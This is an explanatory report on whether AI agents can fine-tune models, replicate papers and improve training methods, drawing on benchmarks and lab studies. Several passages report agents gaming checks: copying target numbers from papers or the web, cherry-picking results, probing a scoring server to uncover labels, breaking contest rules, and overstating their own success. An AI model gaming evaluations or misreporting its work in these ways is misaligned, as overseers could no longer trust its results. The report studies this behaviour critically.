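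### GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna

In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously post-trained Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex. The researcher asked Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable processors, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. OpenAI showed a partly redacted copy of the prompt. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

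Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, soon said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol's task was to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job. This is narrower than designing the training of a commercial model, which the first description suggests. Liu estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

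According to Liu, people had already developed most of the recipe, which is the part of the job that PostTrainBench leaves to the agent. The training script also existed already. Sol's work still has some value, because adapting a recipe to a smaller model can go wrong in many ways and a mistake in a large training job is expensive. But it is closer to engineering than to research on how to train models.

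OpenAI has released too little for outsiders to check even the narrower claim. The text of its launch announcement lists "improving another model" among the tasks in its internal tests, but doesn't describe the Luna run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that came out the same day, rates all three models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. To assess the claim about Luna, an outsider would need:

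- the full prompt and the configuration files as they stood before and after Sol's changes
- a log of the run, including failed launches and anything people did to help
- Luna's scores after Sol's training, next to those from a version that researchers had configured
- confirmation that the model Sol trained is the one OpenAI released, and a list of any later training.

### Has an agent done the survey's fine-tuning task?

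The argument that an agent has done it rests on four premises, which follow the survey's wording:

1. An agent received a one-sentence description of the job.
2. It downloaded an existing open-source language model and trained it further.
3. The model then did better on a benchmark measure fixed in advance.
4. The agent had no more input from humans.

If all four premises hold for a single run, the task is feasible in the survey's sense. The Luna run is a poor candidate because Luna is a closed OpenAI model and nobody outside the company can check the third and fourth premises. The fourth premise is false for the AI Village run. PostTrainBench has better candidates, especially the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent's runs on HumanEval. Over three runs with each of the four base models, that agent raised the average score from 12.8% to 40.2%.

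The first premise is the weakest. The PostTrainBench prompt names the model and the benchmark in its first sentence, but several hundred words of instructions follow, covering the time limit, the installed software, the scoring script and the rules. Taken literally, the survey's wording excludes such a prompt. However, the instructions are nearly identical for all 28 jobs and don't suggest how to train the model. A developer could move them into the scaffold, and a user would then need to type only the first sentence. The difference seems too small to affect whether the task is feasible.

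It is also slightly uncertain whether the agent downloaded the base model, since the machine may already have held a copy. But downloading a model takes one command, and one agent in the early trials downloaded a whole model that it wasn't supposed to use. PostTrainBench specifies which model to use, while the survey requires only that it be an existing open-source one. If the agent has to choose, the AI Village experiment gives some reason to expect bad choices, although almost any model would do if the agent only has to improve on that model's own starting score.

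The third premise is well supported. The score rose 27 points, averaged over four models and three runs, which is far too large a rise to be chance on a benchmark of 164 problems. Better formatting probably explains part of it, but the agent also beat the base models given examples, which scored 31.5%, and the survey requires a higher score on the measure, whatever the reason. Contamination is a more serious worry. The judge found none in this agent's runs, but it could have missed some, especially in public datasets that contain disguised test problems. To overturn the conclusion, contamination would have to explain nearly all of the gains on every benchmark, by every agent.

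Agents were told in the prompt that there would be no user interaction. Some entries still involved manual prompting to continue, but the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent's entry did not.

So an agent has done the survey's fine-tuning task, with a reservation about the length of the prompt. This happened by March 2026, about two years before the date by which the respondents gave it a 50% chance. The bar was low, though, because the task didn't require a large improvement, a large model, a new method or a useful assistant.

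### What this leaves open

Repeatedly adjusting settings and rescoring helps agents fine-tune models, but it can undermine a replication. The agent can read the published result in the paper, and if it keeps changing its settings until its own result matches, it has not tested the paper's claim.

PostTrainBench agents started with the question and the measure of success, and they mostly used training methods that are well documented online. A researcher with an open question also has to decide what to measure and notice when an experiment doesn't address the question. Kirgis and colleagues tested frontier agents on two open questions. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress towards answering them.

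## Replicating a published paper

When an agent sets out to replicate a paper, the question, the method and the answer are already in print. The 2023 respondents still put the even-odds date for this task about seven years later than the one for fine-tuning. How hard the task is depends largely on what the paper's authors have released:

- Reproduction. The authors have released their code and data, and often the weights of their trained model. The agent installs the software, runs it and checks whether the published numbers come out.
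- Retraining. The code and data are public but the weights are not, so the agent has to train the model with the authors' code before it can measure anything. This takes more computing time, and the result depends partly on chance.
- Replication. There is no public code. The agent writes its own from the description in the paper, then trains and measures.

Researchers use these words inconsistently, and many say "reproduce" for all three. The survey uses "replicate", but the standard it cites is loose enough to cover all three.

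### What papers leave out

A machine learning experiment has dozens of settings, such as how much the weights change at each step, how to clean the data and when to stop training. A ten-page paper lists the settings its authors thought were important. The rest stay in the code, often as default values that nobody on the team deliberately chose. The authors may not know which settings matter, because they never varied them.

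Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, tried to replicate 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%), as he describes in *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* in The Gradient. According to *Position* (2026), the success rate rises to 85% when the original authors help. This suggests that authors know things they left out of their papers, although authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers.

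Releasing code does not always make a paper's results reproducible. *CORE-Bench* reports that of 28 papers with public code and data that people had tried to reproduce in 2022, only 18 were completely reproducible. In six cases, people could not fully reproduce the results even after talking to the authors. For example, the code may need old versions of libraries that nobody wrote down, or it may behave differently on another type of processor.

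### The standard the survey uses

The 28 papers come from the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau launched in 2018. The survey's replication task refers to the challenge's standards. Most of the first participants were students who took part as their final project for graduate machine learning courses, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

The 2023 ML Reproducibility Challenge invited people to choose a paper from a top conference and verify its results and claims by repeating the experiments. They could write a new implementation or use the authors' code and data. The rules therefore allow an agent to run the authors' code, although this is not replication in the strict sense.

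The reports go through peer review. In 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the challenge to reports that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has already accepted. The call strongly recommends sharing code but doesn't require it.

NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* doesn't specify how close a result has to be to the published one, or how many of a paper's experiments a report has to cover. It states that reproducibility "is not a binary outcome", and the organisers value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation. They also say the most insightful reports tested a paper's claims in new settings, so a report that only reruns the original code may struggle to be accepted.

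An agent would meet this standard by writing a report that the journal's reviewers accept, whatever its conclusion. The tests described below mostly check just whether the agent obtained the published result. An agent that got a different result and documented it well could therefore satisfy the reviewers but fail such a test.

### Rerunning the authors' code: CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench is the best-known test of reproduction. Its developers started with 5,090 packages of research code on the website CodeOcean and kept 90, setting aside half of them for testing. They kept a package only if its code ran in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command, its results varied little, and the developers could reproduce those results on their own machines. The code comes from papers in computer science, medicine and social science.

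In the hardest version, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, but not the file that sets up the software automatically. It has to install everything, work out which command to run and answer questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a model after ten passes through the data. The agent passes a task only if it gets every question right.

The developers ran each package three times themselves and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall 95% of the time. If the three results have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula for this interval is

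m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or about m ± 5s.

The interval is wider when results vary more, so more answers count as correct. If the three runs agree exactly, *s* is zero and the interval has no width, so an answer that differs only by a rounding error counts as wrong.

In September 2024 the best agent, running on GPT-4o, passed 21% of CORE-Bench's hardest tasks. In December 2025 the benchmark's developers announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that an agent had reached 95%. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the scaffold also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's own scaffold and 78% when Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, ran it in Claude Code.

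The last 17 points came from regrading by hand. The developers found that the automatic grading was too strict on eight tasks, because of zero-width intervals or ambiguous questions, and marked all of Opus 4.5's answers to them correct. They removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a hand-checked score for this agent only, so the automatic score of 78% is the fairer figure to compare with the 21% of 2024.

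Regrading answers marked wrong can only raise a score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues also examined the logs of tasks that agents had passed. They found errors in 15 of the benchmark's tasks and possible shortcuts in 20. In a typical shortcut, the agent could read the answer from a file in the package without running the code. The team corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39.

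Scores stayed high, with an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 passing all 39 tasks and several agents running on OpenAI models passing 38. The team ran five agents five more times each, and those agents passed 93% of the time on average. Agents did about as well on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, so the high scores are not limited to the original fields.

Success still depends heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 passed 95% of the tasks in Codex and 51% in the benchmark's scaffold. On one task, the authors' script crashed in Codex because the path to the working folder was longer than 108 bytes. The model found the cause, changed one setting and got the right answer. In the benchmark's scaffold, the same model found the data folder empty because of broken links. Instead of repairing the links, it looked up the paper's results on the web and submitted a number from a different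 experiment.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) objects that CORE-Bench consists of projects already known to be reproducible. Another experiment by Nadgir and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They chose 20 papers, some award-winning machine learning papers and the rest from social science, without requiring that the results be reproducible. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each paper, in 25 sessions with a GPT-5.4 agent and 25 without.

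The agent did all the work by itself in 19 of its 25 sessions. Sessions without the agent took about twice as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit. The team had no verified answers to compare with, so the experiment shows that the agent can usually complete the process, but not how often its results were right.

### RECLAIM: papers as their authors left them

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on papers with and without public code. A language model went through 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, identifying each paper's central claim and checking what its authors had released. The check was complete for 687 papers. About 33% of these had code, data and weights, 44% lacked only the weights, and 13% had public data but no code. The remaining 10% had no experiments or needed material that wasn't free to download.

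The team then picked 200 papers evenly from the three groups, favouring those with cheap experiments, and checked them by hand. The final benchmark has 100 papers in three tiers: Run (everything released), Retrain (no weights released) and Reimplement (no code released).

Before any agent started, the team chose one number to reproduce from each paper. It came from the experiment that needed the least computation while still supporting the central claim, rather than the largest experiment, which papers usually feature. For example, one paper proposes a more efficient way to adapt a model that matches images with text, and its target is an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agent received the paper, links to any materials released with it, the target number and the required tolerance. It had to work out the experiment's settings on its own. Depending on the paper, it had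 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100 processor.

The team had a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, audit every run to catch agents that had simply copied the target number. They told the auditor to treat the agent's report as unverified and trace each number to the command that produced it. The auditor also checked that the agent had used the right data and scale. It could recompute scores from the saved outputs, but it did not repeat the experiment. It graded each run from 0 to 10, and a grade of 8 or more counted as a reproduction. A serious violation, such as copying the number from the paper, meant a grade of zero, which happened in 53 runs.

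Three people also graded the runs without seeing the auditor's grades. Their judgments of which runs were reproductions matched the auditor's with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means they picked exactly the same runs. If they picked 73 runs, as the auditor did, about 60 were the same. The results below are therefore approximate, probably with errors in both directions.

| Model | Everything released (34 papers) | No weights (33 papers) | No code (33 papers) |
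|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out the strongest models, Claude, GPT and Gemini, because of the cost, so agents in September 2026 could achieve higher rates than the best in this table. Each model they tested had only one attempt at each paper, in a plain scaffold that they deliberately did not adapt to any model.

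Missing code made the clearest difference to the agents' results. When the weights were missing and agents had to train the model themselves, the average over all four agents hardly changed. The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 41% to 27%, but with so few papers this could be chance.

Weaker models are one likely reason these agents failed on most papers with everything released, while other agents pass nearly all of CORE-Bench. The papers are also harder to rerun, because nobody selected them for code that works with one command in 45 minutes. In addition, some software packages had no ready-made version for the type of processor in the team's computers. Without results from the same models on both benchmarks, we can't say how much each factor contributed.

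Failed runs used 29% of their computing budget on average, so lack of computing time was rarely the problem. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In successful runs where agents had to rebuild something, they made such a check before starting the compute-intensive training.

The agents also misjudged their own success. The MiniMax-M2.7 agent claimed 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 10. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent claimed 19, and the auditor confirmed 27.

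### Replica and Faraday: redrawing a hidden figure

The company Inherent tested stronger models. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, Replica, which has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and must run the experiment and draw the missing figure. It has 60 minutes and a seventh of an H200, a data-centre graphics processor. Many of the original experiments were far larger, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the paper's claim.

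The team used Replica to train an agent called Faraday, whose model has 27 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Faraday decides what to test, instructs a coding agent running on GPT-5.5 to write and run the experiments, and checks the results. It learned to do this by trial and error on 242 tasks from machine learning papers. The team kept the other 68 tasks for testing. Those tasks come from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry.

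A match between the two figures is not enough, because an agent could draw the expected curve without doing the experiment. A judge, also running on GPT-5.5, therefore read the code and the log of each run and compared the new figure with the original. It scored the run between 0 and 1 on five criteria:

- how closely the figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
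- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent acted honestly.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first about a third of the time. The 60% is more informative because Faraday had trained on the machine learning tasks. On the science tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

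Some runs differed in ways that matter for a replication. For example, one figure shows that a type of neural network can learn to produce precisely timed signals. When the training failed at first, Faraday's coding agent began setting the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to make the training work. The GPT-5.5 agent working alone chose starting weights that steered the network towards the right answer, then picked a moment in training when the result looked good.

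However, the scores depend heavily on the judge. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank runs and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The judge and the experts had a τ of 0.19, which means they ordered about 60% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. Two experts agreed with each other only slightly more, with a τ of 0.30. The team had picked tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks.

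Faraday was also trained to get high scores from this judge, so part of its lead may come from learning what the judge rewards. In a second study, experts preferred Faraday's run to both competitors' in 29 of 41 cases, but the study used only cases where the judge had already given Faraday a large lead. The team acknowledges that this doesn't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

Replica also has no pass mark, so we can use its scores to compare agents but not to count how many of the 100 papers an agent has replicated. Many of the papers are famous and the agents had internet access, so the agents may have known or found details that someone replicating a new paper would lack. Every agent in the comparison did worse on more recent papers.

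### When the results differ

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 45.2% and an agent replicating it gets 43.9%. The agent may have made a mistake, the paper may be wrong or incomplete, or both may be correct and the difference due to chance.

Chance plays a part because training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so repeating the training with other seeds shows how much the result varies. Suppose the agent uses five seeds and gets an average of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the paper's 45.2% comes from a single run with the same spread, then 95% of the time chance would keep the difference below

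2.78 × 0.6 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 1.8 points.

The actual difference of 1.3 points is therefore unremarkable. But if the paper's figure is also an average over five seeds, the limit falls to

2.31 × 0.6 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.9 points,

and chance is no longer a good explanation. (The multipliers 2.78 and 2.31 allow for the fact that a few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.) The same gap can thus be meaningless or significant depending on how many runs are behind the published number, which is why papers should give error bars and the number of seeds. Some papers report the best run instead of the average. The best of five runs is typically about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, or 0.7 points here, so an honest replication will tend to fall short.

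If chance can't explain the gap, the next step is to reproduce the paper's result for the older method it uses as a comparison. If the agent gets the published number, its data and scoring are probably right, and the fault is likely to be in its version of the new method or in the paper. Running the authors' code, if there is any, can help decide which. Otherwise someone has to ask the authors or find a second team to try independently.

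In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance, while 73 runs succeeded. Nobody had reproduced these papers by hand on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't separate the agents' mistakes from the effects of random seeds and hardware, and some of the 76 runs may have been good replications.

A much larger project in 2026 had the same difficulty when 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted at ICML. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, an automatic judge counted 266 papers as fully reproduced, but independent teams got conflicting results on 242. One agent's failure to replicate a paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper is wrong.

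### Has an agent done the survey's replication task?

The answer depends on how much we think the survey's wording demands:

- Rerunning the authors' code and getting the published result. Agents have done this since at least December 2025, and they do it reliably when the code is in good order.
- Retraining a model with the authors' code and getting the published result. Agents have done this for some papers. The four models in RECLAIM succeeded in 29 of 132 runs, which shows that it is possible but not that it is reliable.
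- Obtaining a paper's central result without its code. Agents have done this too, in 13 of 132 runs. The experiments were fairly cheap, and the benchmark's developers had chosen which number to aim for.
- Writing a report on a paper that meets the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge. None of these tests shows this.

The last reading is closest to the survey's wording. CORE-Bench requires answers to a few questions, RECLAIM requires one number, and Replica requires one figure. To write a report for the challenge, an agent has to decide which of a paper's claims matter, test them, and explain any mismatch well enough to convince reviewers. None of the three teams submitted an agent's report to the journal.

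Even so, the task is probably feasible in the survey's sense. The challenge began as a project for graduate students, and entrants may use the authors' code and may report a failed replication if they argue it well. A leading lab would have a year to build the agent, could use stronger models than those in RECLAIM, and would need the agent to succeed only sometimes. The main reason for doubt is that agents are still bad at judging their own results, which a replication report requires.

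Agents have met the narrower forms of the task, including replication without code for a minority of papers, about nine years before 2035, the year by which respondents gave the task a 50% chance of being achieved. No agent has yet been shown to produce a complete report that passes the challenge's review. The most direct test would be to give an agent a recent paper and let it choose which claims to test and submit its report to the journal without human editing.

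## Improving a training method against a fixed score

An agent that replicates a paper is aiming for a result somebody has already obtained. In a fixed-score task there is no published answer to match. The agent starts from a working method and tries to beat its score, which is a number that a program computes, such as the time training takes or the accuracy of the trained model. It can do so in three ways:

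- Tuning settings. The method stays the same and the agent changes the numbers in it, such as how much the weights change at each step.
- Combining known techniques. The agent adds techniques that other people have published and adjusts them until they work together.
- Inventing a method. The agent comes up with a technique that nobody has described before.

An agent can raise the score by tuning settings, which often helps only the model it tuned them on, or by finding a new method, which can improve many other models. A two-point rise looks the same either way, so someone who knows the literature has to read the agent's code to tell which it was.

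Automatic scoring suits agents because nobody has to judge each attempt. The agent changes the code, trains the model, reads the score and keeps the change if the score improved. If a training run takes five minutes, one processor can test 288 changes a day. Even an agent with poor judgment can make progress this way, since one helpful change in thirty may be enough.

Trying many changes also produces many lucky results, because scores vary with the random seed. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes that make no difference and keeps each one with a score so high that it would occur by chance only 5% of the time. It will keep about 35, and the best score of the 700 will be about three standard deviations above the average. Someone has to rerun the winning code with new random seeds or try it on a different model to find out which gains are real.

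### RE-Bench and autoresearch

RE-Bench (2024), METR's set of seven machine learning engineering tasks, was an early comparison of agents and human experts given equal time. According to a later METR analysis (2026), agents did better than people on short time budgets and worse on long ones. The agents made quick gains and then stalled, while people kept improving. Since RE-Bench, researchers have given agents days instead of hours, and problems that many people have already worked on.

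Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, drew wide attention to the approach in March 2026 with a system he called autoresearch. He let a coding agent spend two days trying to improve how a small language model was trained (Fortune, 2026). The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved the training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster.

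The test on the larger model shows that at least some of the changes are real improvements, because a lucky score on one model would not make another train faster. The number of successes proves little by itself, since 20 in 700 attempts is fewer than the 35 that luck alone produces in the example above. Karpathy said the changes were real but not yet ground-breaking research. In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. The agent cut the training time from 1.8 hours to 1.65, partly by changing the model's architecture.

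### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun began in May 2024. Contestants train a language model with 124 million weights on eight H100 processors, and the clock stops when its validation loss reaches 3.28. Training reduces −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Validation loss is the average of −log *p* over text kept out of the training data. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical *p* of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27.

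By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In April, METR (2026) sorted these records by how original they were and where the ideas came from. The best-known invention is Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that converts a model's errors into changes to its weights). An ordinary update changes a weight matrix strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. If the update is G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains their strengths, Muon uses roughly UVᵀ instead, so every direction gets about the same strength. The developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon. By contrast, record 12 made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released software library.

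Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rates all four as shallow to moderate in originality. One of the agents, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. The records don't show how closely people directed the agents or how many attempts failed. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes related problems in the company's own contest, where coding agents made experiments easier to run but made it harder to review entries and decide who deserved credit.

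In July, METR published a test of agents working alone on the speedrun. Six agents started from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 processors and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. When METR reran the agents' best versions many times, the apparent progress of the agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The Claude Opus 4.8 agent had made training about 1.5% faster, and the GPT-5.5 agent about 1%.

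To compare these gains with human work, METR used interviews with two leading contributors to estimate that people need about 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same speed-up. Above that budget, people would achieve a larger speed-up for the same money. The horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. With $3,300, people would be expected to gain 3,300 / 2,500 ≈ 1.3%, the same as the Opus agent had gained after spending that amount.

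The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. They shrink to $120 and $160 if people need only $1,000 for each 1%, and grow to $14,400 and $9,400 if people need $10,000. METR counted the cost of computing for the agents but not for people, who said they had spent little on it, so the comparison slightly favours people.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and estimated that about 70% of the ideas would be acceptable, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading the training data, which the GPT-5.5 agent found by timing the steps of a training run. Other changes were too specific to the contest's target. For example, the same agent froze part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which saves time in the contest but is too brittle to be much use elsewhere.

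### Prime Intellect's longer runs

The AI company Prime Intellect used a different track of the speedrun. Contestants on this track minimise the number of training steps instead of the time, and may change only the optimizer, the starting weights and related settings. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 processor-hours. The Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990.

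This was not an autonomous success by the definition used here, because people intervened about 100 times. Most interventions were checks on progress, but people also stepped in when an agent broke the rules, concentrated too much on one method or needed a restart. The Claude agent found Contra-Muon, a human contestant's method that became part of the agent's record, only after a restart led it to read the latest submissions. Before that restart, it had repeatedly stopped to wait for instructions, although it had been prompted to keep going.

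To test invention directly, Prime Intellect also did a series of runs in which the agents could pursue only ideas that passed a novelty check. The agents proposed many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry claimed 2,600, so an agent that got down to *s* steps had closed

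(3,290 − *s*) / (3,290 − 2,600)

of the gap. These were five of the best results:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |

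For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. At that point, two runs with the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, so the ten-step difference between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too small to show which model did better. Claude Fable 5 has a much larger lead. The model had more time than the others, but it was already ahead after 24 hours.

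Nearly all the agents found similar ideas, but the better agents ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests with several random seeds, removed parts that no longer helped, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed. Late in its run, the Fable 5 agent began testing pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but improved it together. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect can't tell whether the contest's format or the models' abilities caused this.

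The best of these agents cut the number of steps by 17%, while METR's best agent cut the training time by only 1.5%. Newer models probably explain part of the gap, but the starting points also differed. METR's agents began with code that already included the easy gains from dozens of earlier records. Prime Intellect's agents began with a plain baseline and could add techniques they had learned about in training. Prime Intellect also cites a less favourable test by another company, Intology, in which agents had about 2.7 days and no internet access, and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

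### Does it matter if agents only recombine?

One objection to these results is that agents are only rearranging what people have already discovered. Prime Intellect's own description of its runs supports this objection, since all the winning components resembled published ones.

The history of the speedrun suggests that people mostly did the same. In METR's classification, ideas imported directly from papers or software made training 6.7 times faster, ideas adapted from earlier work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the speedrun made it only another 1.6 times faster. METR also points out that the four records crediting agents look much like recent human records chosen at random. Four cases are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's.

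This reply is right about the value of recombination but doesn't account for its limits. Somebody had to invent the techniques that contestants imported. Borrowed ideas also became scarcer. One of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR estimates in its July analysis that inventing a change takes about eight times as much effort as copying one that yields the same gain. An agent that can only recombine should therefore improve quickly at first and slow down as it uses up known techniques, which fits the pattern in RE-Bench.

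### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave agents a problem with more room for new methods. The problem comes from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. If future models are more capable than people, their human supervisors will sometimes make mistakes that the models could have avoided. Researchers imitate this situation with two models. A weak model, the teacher, labels training examples and gets some wrong, and a stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is to find a training method that brings the student close to the performance it would have reached with correct labels.

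Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure this as the share of the performance gap recovered. If the teacher scores W, the student scores C when it trains on correct labels, and it scores S when it uses the method under test, the share is

(S − W) / (C − W).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. The shares for PostTrainBench and the speedrun use the same formula with different reference points, so shares from different tests are not comparable.

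The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher model had half a billion weights and the student model had four billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days (800 agent-hours in total), sharing code and findings through a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

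People supplied some of the direction by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as weighting some training examples more than others. In a comparison run without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Giving them a fixed workflow made them perform worse, because they could no longer run a small test before committing to a full experiment.

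Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' methods as simple and intuitive, but call a few "alien". One of these, which scored 0.75, uses the student's internal representation of each training example, which is a long list of numbers. The teacher's label for an example is more likely to be right if the teacher gave the same label to examples with similar lists. The method combines this signal with three others, keeps the half of the examples that look most useful, and trains the student on them. All four signals are familiar in machine learning, so the method is arguably a new combination rather than a new kind of technique.

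The scores of 0.97 and 0.23 do not fairly compare agents with people. The researchers spent their week adjusting existing methods, while the agents had far more working hours and could build new ones. The agents could also send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Some found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but an agent that honestly submits hundreds of times is also fitting its method to the test.

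Results on other data are therefore better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging mathematical answers and 0.47 in judging code, about double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at judging code.

Anthropic could not show that the methods work on a much larger model. When it tried one on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 0.78 of the gap. If their more detailed account is right, nobody has reported how the 0.97 method performs at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their own simple way of querying the large model caused the failure. They add that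 the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later Anthropic study, made it harder for agents to overfit. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

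The agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and they never saw the test questions. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these shares using the geometric mean, which is the *n*-th root of the product of *n* numbers. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%. If it makes no progress on any one benchmark, its overall score is zero. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

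For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. In an early test at a much larger scale, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten behaviours. This result is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 experiment, but it does not show that the trained version was as well aligned as the released model in other ways.

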